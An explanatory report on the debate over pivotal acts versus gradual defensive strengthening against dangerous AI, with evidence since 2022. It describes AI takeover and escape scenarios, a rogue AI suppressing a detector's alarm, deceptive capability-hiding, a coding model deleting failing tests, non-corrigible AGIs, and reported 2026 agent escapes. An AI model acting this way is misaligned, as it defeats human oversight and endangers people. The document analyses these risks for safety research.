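# Evidence since 2022 on pivotal acts and gradual strengthening against dangerous AI

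## The problem both strategies try to solve

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm and how people could prevent it. Much of their technical work is about how a developer can build a single AI system that reliably does what the developer intends. In 2022, several researchers publicly debated what should happen if one developer succeeds while others keep building. One group held that the successful developer must use its AI for a single decisive act that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. The other held that many people and institutions, using many AI systems over several years, could strengthen the world's defenses until a dangerous AI had little left to exploit.

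Both groups started from the same problem, which a hypothetical case illustrates. In January, a careful company finishes an AI that follows instructions and can do most research and engineering better than people can. A rival with similar chips and access to the same published research has skipped much of the safety work, and by September it can train an equally strong system. Nobody, including the rival, knows what that system will do once it is too strong for anyone to switch off. The careful company's success does not remove this danger. The company has a powerful AI and eight months to act, but no authority over the rival.

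In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described what he called "the AI deployment problem": a developer who moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, and one who moves too slowly may let someone less cautious cause it.

### The terms of the dispute

*Alignment* means an AI's behavior matches what its developers intend, in the situations they tested and in those they did not. A coding model that deletes a failing test so that a broken program appears to work is misaligned in a small way.

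People set very different standards for "alignment", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic writer in this dispute, sets a lenient one. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, and his *AGI Ruin* (2022) is the best-known case for a pivotal act. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) *AGI Ruin* says he would settle for a powerful AGI that carried out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible in principle. He guesses that researchers could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He argues that they are in danger because they have no such textbook and may get only one attempt.

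The *first critical try* is the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity, when nobody could correct a failure of alignment afterwards. If such an AI has the wrong goals and copies itself beyond its developers' reach, the developers never get to build a corrected version. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, places this try at the first moment when an AI could take over if it chose to. From then on, safety depends on the AI's choices and can no longer rest on its inability to take over.

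A first critical try can be low-risk. Carlsmith points out that anyone who takes a first sip from a bottle of water is making one with respect to poison. People have also got very hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, mostly by practicing in safer settings that closely resembled the real one. The worry with AI is that the practice may not resemble the real thing. Carlsmith also extends the idea to cases where no AI ever becomes strong enough to win alone. A group of AIs might be able to win by coordinating, or many AIs might each grab power separately, over a short or long period, until people had lost control.

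Before that point, developers can still repair their mistakes, and some plan to. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes it a top priority to build safeguards that let a developer change course after discovering that it has built or released a misaligned model. Such a plan works only if the problem is discovered while people can still act on it.

A *pivotal act* is one deliberate action, usually taken with the help of a powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building an AI that could destroy the world. Yudkowsky's stock example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI models. He says he does not advocate this and uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take. The term originally had a broader meaning. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes a 2015 article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed,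 that defined pivotal acts as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

Under either definition, an act is pivotal because of its effect, whether or not it involves force. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What you Think they are* gives the deliberately silly example of eating ten bananas in a minute, which would be a pivotal act if it prevented the release of any misaligned AGI. The term is associated with taking over the world because nobody knows of an act that harmless that would work, and stopping every other developer from building a technology seems to require a great deal of control over the world.

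The AI researcher Andrew Critch's term *pivotal process* means a change as large as a pivotal act, but brought about piecemeal by many institutions. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part, even though the finished system might be identical.

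*Gradual strengthening* means using successive AI systems to improve defenses, alignment research, monitoring and policy, so that a later dangerous AI has few weaknesses to exploit. A developer might use this year's model to find and repair flaws in widely used software, leaving next year's hostile model fewer ways to break in. Paul Christiano was the leading advocate of this view in 2022. Filan (2021) introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had earlier run OpenAI's language-model alignment team. His position partly overlaps with Critch's. Critch objects to getting the whole pivot from one actor but still wants a pivot, whereas Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, holds that no particular act needs to be pivotal.

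How much any of these strategies can do depends partly on *lead time*, which is how long the most advanced developer has a capability before others have it. If one company's model can break into well-defended networks in March and no other company's can until September, the lead time is six months. A *follower* is a developer that reaches a capability after the leader. Yudkowsky's recurring example of a follower in 2022 was Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, which he imagined catching up with the leader and destroying the world six months later. He guessed that five other actors would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

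Some followers need to develop very little because they can use an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025 and cannot recall the copies people downloaded. This matters for both strategies because, once a model is published, everyone with enough hardware can decide how cautiously to use it, not only its developer.

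The *offense-defense balance* is whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have similar means. Suppose an attacker and a software company use the same AI and find the same flaw in the company's program on the same day. Defense gains more if the company can repair every copy that evening, but offense gains more if customers take months to install the repair. The balance can differ between fields, so an advantage for defenders in software may not extend to biological viruses. One commenter on Critch's first essay about pivotal acts, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), asked why anyone should assume that AI favors offense so heavily that a safe leading project could not protect people while other projects continued.

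Another commenter on the same essay said "the biggest crux" is whether someone could persuade the United Nations, or "humanity", to act on AI risk. A crux is a question on which a person's conclusion depends. The commenter observed that people who think such persuasion is possible generally don't favor a pivotal act by a single developer, while people who think it is hopeless sometimes do. If the commenter is right, evidence about how governments respond to warnings should lead people to switch sides, and further argument about whether AI is dangerous should change hardly anyone's mind.

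### Why 2022 is the baseline

The dispute is older than 2022. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* reports that its author began to hear people discuss the term only in 2020, and that it spread quickly once MIRI released a series of written debates from 2021. Shah and Yudkowsky held the last of those debates, with comments from several others, and Christiano took part in the question session afterward. The fullest statements of the two positions appeared within a few months of each other in 2022. Critch posted his first essay on April 19. *AGI Ruin* followed in June, Critch's second essay on June 17, and Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky on June 19.

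OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The spring and summer texts therefore record what each side expected before AI had a mass market, before most governments had a policy on advanced AI, and before anyone could watch many companies try to catch up with a leader. DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, two of the developers that matter most to the question of followers, did not yet exist. Nobody could have fitted these arguments to later evidence. Karnofsky's essay is a partial exception because he published it on December 22, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, but he was still too early to have seen much of what followed.

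The 2022 texts work poorly as forecasts. Yudkowsky described *AGI Ruin* as a poorly organized list of rants. Christiano wrote his response in what he called the same rambling style, and warned that he was mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them. Neither provided a list of dated predictions that could now be scored, but both made some claims specific enough to turn out true or false, such as Yudkowsky's guess about how soon others would catch up and Christiano's expectation that AI would meaningfully speed up research well before it became catastrophically dangerous.

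Much of the evidence since 2022 comes from three bodies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and reports each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, so it has some connection to the dispute. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the computing power and money that go into AI and combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. Neither the time horizon nor the ECI existed in 2022, so comparing claims from that time with these measures always takes some interpretation.

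Six AI developers come up most often in this report. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. The others are Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which is the best known of several Chinese developers that publish their models' parameters.

### What both sides accept

Both sides of this dispute fear AI. Christiano began his reply to Yudkowsky with a long list of agreements, the first being that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He thinks this is much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies. He also thinks there is a good chance it would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition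 in years rather than decades, with a real chance of months. Critch also agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.

Both sides also doubt that the world could simply decline to build powerful AI. Yudkowsky argues that chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so even if every powerful actor held back, they would only postpone the deadline. Removing it would require halting both hardware and software progress worldwide. Christiano calls "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem because it needs a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a challenge of this sort, but the COVID-19 pandemic led him to lower that estimate. He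 leaves more room for restraint to succeed than Yudkowsky does, but neither would base a plan on everyone holding back.

Engineers usually solve a technical problem because their failures force them to, but Christiano grants that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. A developer who neglects it may therefore not suffer commercially until it is too late, which helps explain why careless followers are likely. He adds that there may never be a "fire alarm", an event after which everyone agrees that the danger is real.

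He even agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he writes that they can learn something about it from experiments beforehand. Yudkowsky does not quite deny this, since *AGI Ruin* allows that researchers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The two disagree about how much of that information will still hold when the system is strong enough to kill.

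Only a fairly small group agrees on all this. Many AI researchers doubt that an AI could ever take power from humanity, so they hardly face the choice between the two strategies. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that some of the large laboratories had leaders who openly disdained all talk of AGI safety. Both sides see such people as part of the problem, because a developer who does not believe in the danger has no reason to hold back because of it.

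In his April essay, Critch agrees with advocates of a pivotal act about the danger but not about the response. He numbers the steps of the argument he had heard from dozens of people: (1) AGI could cause human extinction; (2) if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one; (3) therefore the first group should use its AGI to build the means of destroying the other groups' hardware. Critch accepts the first step, and accepts the second after changing "the group allows" to "the world allows", but he rejects the third.

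## The case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky needs more than the danger from other projects to show that someone must destroy their hardware. He tries to supply the rest of the argument in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, mostly by ruling out the gentler things a careful developer might do instead.

### From many builders to one large act

Yudkowsky guesses that five other actors will follow the first within two years. As chips spread and algorithms improve, building an AGI takes a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, so weaker and weaker groups can do it. Anyone working on alignment therefore has a deadline. He thinks humanity also gets only one try, and that either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

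Even if the three richest laboratories all stopped in the same week, algorithms would keep improving and weaker groups would build dangerous AI later. The one exception Yudkowsky gave was a complete worldwide halt, which he mentioned in half a sentence in 2022 and which later became MIRI's main policy.

A developer might also build only an AI too weak to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky calls such a system "passively safe" because its weakness keeps it safe without upkeep. A sponge is passively safe too, he writes, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research from catching up six months later. When people suggest using AI only for a harmless-sounding task, he finds that the task either requires powerful and dangerous thinking or leaves every other laboratory free to carry on.

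Yudkowsky concludes that the first developer must get a strong AI to do one very large thing while few others have such an AI. This follows only if a single unaligned AGI can kill everyone no matter how many aligned ones exist. Yudkowsky believes it can. Elsewhere in the same list, he describes an AI that orders proteins by email, pays someone to mix them, and ends up with machinery that kills everybody within the same second. But if aligned AIs could reliably fend off such an attack, nobody would need to stop other people from building AGI.

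### "Burn all GPUs" as a gauge

Yudkowsky thought every real candidate for a sufficiently large act lay outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people treat as respectable, and he expected them all to stay there. He therefore chose an example he could disown, burning all GPUs with nanomachines. The nanomachines would have to find every chip in a complicated open environment, and aligning an AI for that job would be needlessly difficult, but the example still gives a rough idea of how powerful the AI would have to be.

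Yudkowsky also uses the idea of a pivotal act to test alignment proposals, by asking how a proposal would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Suppose a company plans to have engineers approve each step its AI suggests. That may work well for software repairs, but if the AI is designing machinery that no engineer understands, the engineers cannot tell a good design from a lethal one. Yudkowsky says many clever-sounding proposals fail like this, because the system they produce is either too weak for the job or strong enough but no longer easy to align.

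In his reply to Critch's second essay, Yudkowsky said he had also chosen such a harsh example to be frank about how frightening these plans are. He asked who would run Critch's network of pulse-emitting devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to a country that refused. He thought Critch's version sounded milder because Critch had left those parts vague. This is a fair challenge, and it applies equally to the worldwide halt Yudkowsky now favors, which must also deal with countries that refuse.

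### The missing weak act

A "pivotal weak act" would be something that an AI could do while still weak enough to be passively safe, and that would stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky says none exists. He argues that people cannot stop all the other developers without AI, because those developers do not want to be stopped and have roughly equal means. The AI must therefore contribute something its makers were not close to working out, and an AI able to do that is no longer weak enough to be passively safe. His example of a safe but insufficient act is having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He writes that this would be "cool" but would not prevent some laboratory or open-source group from destroying the world.

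He also doesn't think a developer could train an AI to be strong at the one useful task and harmless at everything else, because any method that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Nor could the developer train the AI through repeated attempts at the act itself, since people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs. The AI's good behavior in safe training would therefore have to carry over to something it had never done.

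None of this is a proof. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a weak act should exist, and he reports that people have looked for one without success. The most doubtful step is the inference that if people could not do something, an AI that does it must think of things people could not. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could do work that people understand but are too few to do. This leaves open whether any amount of such work could stop every other developer, and Yudkowsky would surely say it could not. Critch agrees that no weak act exists, but takes this as a reason why no single institution should attempt a strong one.

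### Bensinger on extra steps and lost time

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, defended pivotal acts in the comments on Critch's second essay. He welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but objected to stigmatizing pivotal acts. He wanted people to look for acts that were less destructive than melting GPUs and easier to align. He suggested that a developer could use AGI to build whole-brain emulations (computer simulations of particular people's brains) and run thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers. The copies could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would be far less destructive, but it would still require a powerful AGI, since nobody in 2022 was close to emulating even one human brain.

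Bensinger expected a plan with many steps and actors to have more places to fail. He thought the added complexity would also hide the part of the plan that saves the world, making flaws harder to spot, and would encourage design by committee. He described this as a drawback to weigh and did not claim that the simplest plan is always best.

He worried more about time. He expected that once some group knew how to build AGI, an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless somebody completed a pivotal act or process first. He also expected careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. He therefore favored slowing the whole field down in 2022, but strongly opposed slowing a careful project once it was building and deploying its AGI. The careful company in the earlier example had eight months before its rival caught up. If it spends five of them negotiating with governments, it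 has three left to check and use its AI, so it may run out of time or skip some of the checks.

Critch had called a distributed process "safer", and Bensinger replied that the word can mean either that a project is less likely to cause harm itself or that harm is less likely overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests, which reduced the risk that a test would harm someone, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. Similarly, a careful project that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but the world may be more likely to suffer one.

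He added that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to be able to discuss such acts openly. This is a good argument for open discussion, but it doesn't address Critch's main worry, that a laboratory known to be planning such an act would frighten its rivals into racing. If Critch is right, preparing for a pivotal act would increase the danger in the 90% of cases where humanity doesn't need one.

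### Why well-behaved AIs might not protect everyone

Yudkowsky and Bensinger both assumed that aligned AIs could not guard the world while other people kept building AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined that assumption in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He thought that powerful AGIs would fail to protect people in many scenarios, even if they were successfully aligned.

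One reason is that the offense-defense balance favors the attacker, since an AI trying to kill people with a virus needs only one that works, while a defender has to protect people against every virus it might use. Another is that defenders need people's trust. A hospital network's owners may refuse to let even a well-behaved AI rewrite their systems without approval, and an out-of-control AI does not wait for approval. Defenders also have limited resources. Some attacks may be so hard to survive that the only good defense is to prevent the bad AGI from existing, which again means interfering with other people's projects.

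The point about trust adds the most to Yudkowsky's case, because it does not depend on alignment being hard. A developer might have a trustworthy AI but be unable to convince others that it is safe to trust. Progress on alignment would then do little for the world's defenses unless others could verify it.

Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, which left him with some extreme options. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI. They could build friendly but non-corrigible AGIs, which would not accept correction or shutdown, and let them defend the world as they saw fit. Or they could build a massive defense system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He thought people were unlikely to do any of these, and that an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous.

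*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* comes close to the first option. Its author hopes that whoever first controls an obedient AGI will declare a global moratorium on building more, promise to share the benefits so that other governments join, and use the AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. This is still a pivotal act, though it looks more like a treaty than an attack. The author is openly unsure of the central premise, that people will become sensible once faced with a real AGI.

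### From an AI-enabled act to an enforced halt

The best-known advocates of the 2022 argument no longer recommend using AI for a pivotal act, and they never thought it had a good chance of working. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April 1, 2022, a MIRI co-founder announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy, ostensibly as a joke. *AGI Ruin* followed two months later.

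In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, and to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. The limit would fall over the years to make up for better algorithms, which follows from his 2022 argument that if algorithms keep improving, restraint only delays the danger. He wanted no exception for militaries, and he wanted states to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. As in his 2022 argument, the target is the world's supply of AI chips, but governments would control it instead of an AI.

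MIRI announced a matching change of strategy in early 2024. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that "until recently" the institute had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI. He said the strategy changed because MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. At a US Senate forum, for example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone present for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons but qualifies "hopeful" with "relatively speaking". Bourgon considered policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of.

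Bourgon says that Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares believe humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They want people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps through brain emulation, and leave alignment to those smarter people. A forum commenter likewise wrote that he no longer considered AI-enabled pivotal acts the best way forward. The commenter is very probably Bensinger, since the act he describes is the same emulation plan. When someone suggested keeping forceful options in reserve in case a halt failed, he asked how anyone would know it had failed before it was too late to try something else.

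In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction, even if a careful company built it. The 2022 plan needed at least one developer who could build a powerful AI and survive using it, and they do not think any developer can. MIRI (2025) reached the same conclusion that month about a single project under tight international controls, with all other development banned. It wrote that by far the most likely result is that everyone dies. That project would have no competitors trying to catch up, so the danger must come from its own AI.

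*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same doubt. In it, MIRI's technical governance team compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The closest to a pivotal act is a US national project, in which the American government races ahead and uses its lead to control AI development everywhere. The "light-touch" scenario resembles the present, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. Under "threat of sabotage", states hold one another back by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. The team rated the risks of each as follows.

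| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in, such as lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An "off switch" here means the legal, technical and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. The ratings are the team's judgments, and the low ones in the top row apply to a halt that states have already managed to set up. The team admits that setting one up would be difficult, that a halt is not a complete strategy, and that it might have to last for decades.

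Members of the team later drafted an example agreement, which Abecassis, one of them, presents as a defensive military coalition like those former enemies have sometimes formed against a common threat. So the plan still includes force, but a group of states would now use it. The team thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but sees no political will to do so yet and warns that advances in AI could make it less effective. Since many governments would each have to act, the halt resembles what Critch calls a pivotal process, although MIRI wants it to be far more abrupt and complete than the word "piecemeal" suggests.

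MIRI has not softened its demand since. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent disaster. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective shutdown treaty. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* summarizes an interview published in October 2026, in which Soares still wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. He would let researchers continue with specialized systems, such as those for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

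MIRI still holds most of its 2022 premises after this change. It expects dangerous capabilities to spread, and its governance team lists that spread as a reason halting becomes harder. It still regards partial restraint as a delay, and it doubts that defensive uses of AI can make up for careless developers because, for example, biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. But it has given up hope that a leading developer could align an AI strong enough for the act, and it is somewhat less pessimistic about governments. If other developers caught up faster, that would therefore strengthen the case for stopping everyone, but it would not restore the case for letting one developer go first.

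### What one should expect to see if this view is right

If Yudkowsky's premises are true, we should expect leading developers to be only slightly ahead of their rivals, and each dangerous capability to soon reach developers with less computing power than the first one had. We should also expect a leading company's rivals to mostly keep going when it pauses, and more careful companies to fall behind or feel pressure to be less careful.

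If the case for a pivotal act is right, we would also expect AI to bring real benefits to defenders without reducing the number of people who can build something dangerous. Defenses would lag wherever many separate owners have to install them, most of all in biology. Any AI strong enough to transform the world's defenses would itself be dangerous, and would misbehave in ways that weaker models did not. *AGI Ruin* predicts that many alignment problems, such as an AI deliberately pretending to be more aligned than it is, will not appear naturally while systems are still too weak to be dangerous.

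Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) believe some of this is already happening. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, they cite the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, which they put at the level of a nation-state, and agents that escaped from OpenAI's control and broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. These events fit the rival view about as well as theirs, since people survived the failures, investigated them and could try to correct them. The two views differ more clearly over what comes next. Yudkowsky expects such corrections to work on the systems that prompted them and then fail on the first AI strong enough to kill everyone.

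## The case for gradually strengthening the world

Christiano also expected some developers to neglect alignment, but he disagreed about what a careful developer should do in the meantime. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "seems misguided". He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger in several ways at once, none of which would have to stop every other project. He thought the search for a single decisive act had given people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do.

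### Using up the openings

Christiano said that aligned AI can advance alignment research, help demonstrate how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

Christiano uses the physics term "free energy" to mean easy gains that nobody has taken yet. A hostile AI that escaped into a world with few other AIs could take over millions of computers through flaws nobody had repaired, and earn money at work no other AI was doing. If well-behaved AIs had already found most of those flaws and were competing for the same work, an equally clever hostile AI would grow more slowly, and people would have more time to notice it.

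Christiano did not spell out his reasoning, but it is fairly easy to infer. A careless developer threatens everyone only if its AI is misaligned and can overpower the rest of the world. Better research makes misalignment less likely, since even a careless company may adopt a safety method that is cheap and ready to use. Using up free energy makes a misaligned AI less able to overpower everyone else. Demonstrations may persuade companies and governments to slow down while this work continues. Partial success at any of these still helps, whereas a pivotal act that misses one laboratory may achieve nothing.

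All of this requires AI to become useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, which Christiano thought it would. He expected AI systems to start proposing research ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes well before any AI could double the pace of AI research. By the time AI could do that, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He granted that this doesn't eliminate the problem, because if people cannot solve alignment, it is unclear why AIs would. But he argued that AI would speed up work on both safety and capabilities, so one cannot assume that self-improving AI will outpace safety research. This holds only if developers give safety research a fair share of the AI labor.

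Christiano also doubted that an AI would hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and training favors models that do them. So he argued that before any AI can design molecular machinery, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This argument is good for abilities that developers train for and test, but weaker for abilities they don't look for, since a model could show everything it can do in programming and still hide how well it can deceive people.

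Yudkowsky had argued that an AI's good behavior on small, safe tasks might not carry over to an enormous, dangerous one. Christiano replied that developers were unlikely to need an AI to go straight from one to the other. He expected the first AIs that transform technology to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects with many people. He also expected developers to keep training the systems as their capabilities gradually grew.

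People would still have to check the work. Yudkowsky thought they could not verify the plans of an AI much smarter than they are, while Christiano answered that in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Carlsmith takes a position between them in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He is most hopeful about automating work that people can check through experiments or formal methods. Experiments might be enough to check a proposed test for deception in today's models, because researchers can train a deceptive model and see whether the test catches it. An argument that a method will still work on a far stronger AI is much harder to check.

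One of Christiano's more optimistic claims was that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of the world. When a commenter called that a high bar, he agreed that the claim was incorrect, though he still thought AI's contribution might be large compared with people's.

### Why states would object

Christiano also objected to pivotal acts on political grounds. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming power and uses it for something fairly limited, such as restricting who may own powerful computers. Christiano pointed out that the same power would let the laboratory dictate anything else it liked, so existing states would correctly see the laboratory as a threat to their existence, whatever it promised. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over the world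 in secret, and how forcefully governments would respond if they suspected it.

Christiano thought that getting governments to restrict powerful computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but that its chances were still much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival. Someone who expects the pivotal act to fail almost every time should therefore not dismiss politics just because it usually fails. MIRI made much the same comparison when it turned to policy in 2024.

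Christiano's plan also risks running out of time. He wrote that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He also thought no existing plan for aligning AI was very likely to work without a lot of trial and revision. If the change took only months, people might know how to strengthen their defenses but fail to do it in time.

### Critch on intentions and institutions

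In his April essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch argues that a laboratory planning a pivotal act would do harm long before it carried one out. His example is an institution that intends to shut down all rival AGI projects, perhaps by hacking them, destroying their chips with tiny robots, turning the public against them or threatening them. It would need employees who could tolerate an adversarial attitude toward the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop cooperating with it. As it grew and people came and went, its employees would begin to distrust one another. If it obtained a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

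Rivals would also learn of the plan, partly from people who changed jobs. Critch expected these rivals to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and to take more risks to get to AGI first. In his June essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people willing to break into another company for the greater good, because they might also walk out with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

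These predictions are plausible, but Critch gives no example of an AI laboratory where they came true. He reported with relief that none of the successful laboratories planned a pivotal act. If so, any racing between them at the time must have had other causes, and the lack of such a plan is not enough to prevent a race.

Critch also argues that the company doesn't have to do everything alone. Before it builds AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those people can then help to regulate AI. Critch wants humanity to have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or an irresponsible country developing one unsafely, but he objects to AGI developers building it. He thinks a process shared among several states and institutions is safer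 because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it causes less alarm, though he doesn't claim that humanity will manage it.

One commenter on the April essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned, godlike AI in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no special technology. Real plans need some of both. Weaker AIs are safer to test and align, but a plan that relies on them needs more cooperation. This trade-off describes Critch's position well and explains why someone with little faith in governments would find that position unattractive.

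### How coercive is the "immune system"?

Yudkowsky thought Critch's "AI immune system" sounded mild only because it was vague about enforcement. He also asked whether Critch's far more secure internet meant having superhuman AIs rewrite the world's software so that nobody could break in, even through hardware faults.

Other commenters tried to fill in the details. One argued that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack, if each has a narrow job, fixed code and very few connections to the outside. Another answered that a detector of rogue AI could hardly work like that, because it would need a lot of varied information and frequent updates, which would give a clever AI ways to attack it. The AI might keep the alarm from sounding until it had moved to computers the pulses couldn't reach. The first commenter noted that a pulse emitter might in practice have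 to be an explosive warhead, so a false alarm would mean launching a missile. If the suspected AI were in China or Russia, the system might have to fire into another country.

Yudkowsky is right that such a system would be coercive, even if many institutions shared the work. Critch could reply that the coercion would be narrower, because the emitters would fire only on equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI, while burning all GPUs would punish careful and careless people alike. It also matters who uses the force, because a government that installs emitters on its own territory under its own laws is doing something close to policing, while a company that destroys computers in foreign countries is attacking those countries.

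This defense fails when a country refuses to take part. If the others leave that country alone, a rogue AI has a place to operate. If they force the country to comply, they may start a war. Critch has no answer to this, and he explicitly set aside the question of whether his example would be enough to make humanity safe. He makes a good case that no laboratory should plan to act alone, but he doesn't show that many institutions could provide this defense without frightening anyone. One commenter suggested that perhaps nobody in the discussion could name a sufficient strategy made up entirely of politically respectable steps.

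### Karnofsky's six measures

Karnofsky went further than Critch or Christiano in describing what careful developers and governments should do from day to day. He recommended six measures.

Careful developers should put much more effort into alignment than they need to sell a product, because training can teach an AI to conceal bad behavior from people who could still correct it. They should also assess how dangerous their systems are and share what they find. Evidence of serious danger might slow down a skeptical company, and evidence that the danger was low would let careful companies move faster. Developers should try to avoid races too, through agreements or even mergers, though such deals might violate antitrust law.

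The fourth measure is to be selective about sharing information. A developer might publish a useful safety technique, show a dangerous capability only to people it trusts, and guard its models' parameters so that a careless group cannot steal them. The fifth is global monitoring, in which governments find dangerous projects and stop them. Karnofsky imagined this starting with voluntary promises by companies, which governments would later turn into regulations and treaties.

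The last is *defensive deployment*, which means releasing AI only once it is safe enough, but then quickly, to reduce the danger from less careful developers. Safe AIs could repair software, look for signs of rogue AI and compete with it for money and allies. The careful company from the first section would use some of its eight months to get such systems into hospitals, banks and power companies before its rival's AI was ready.

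The six measures work only if careful actors together are always strong enough to stop careless ones from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. Careful developers therefore cannot give up building powerful AI, since the careless would then have the stronger systems. Karnofsky found the situation nerve-racking even if a safe AI takes only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

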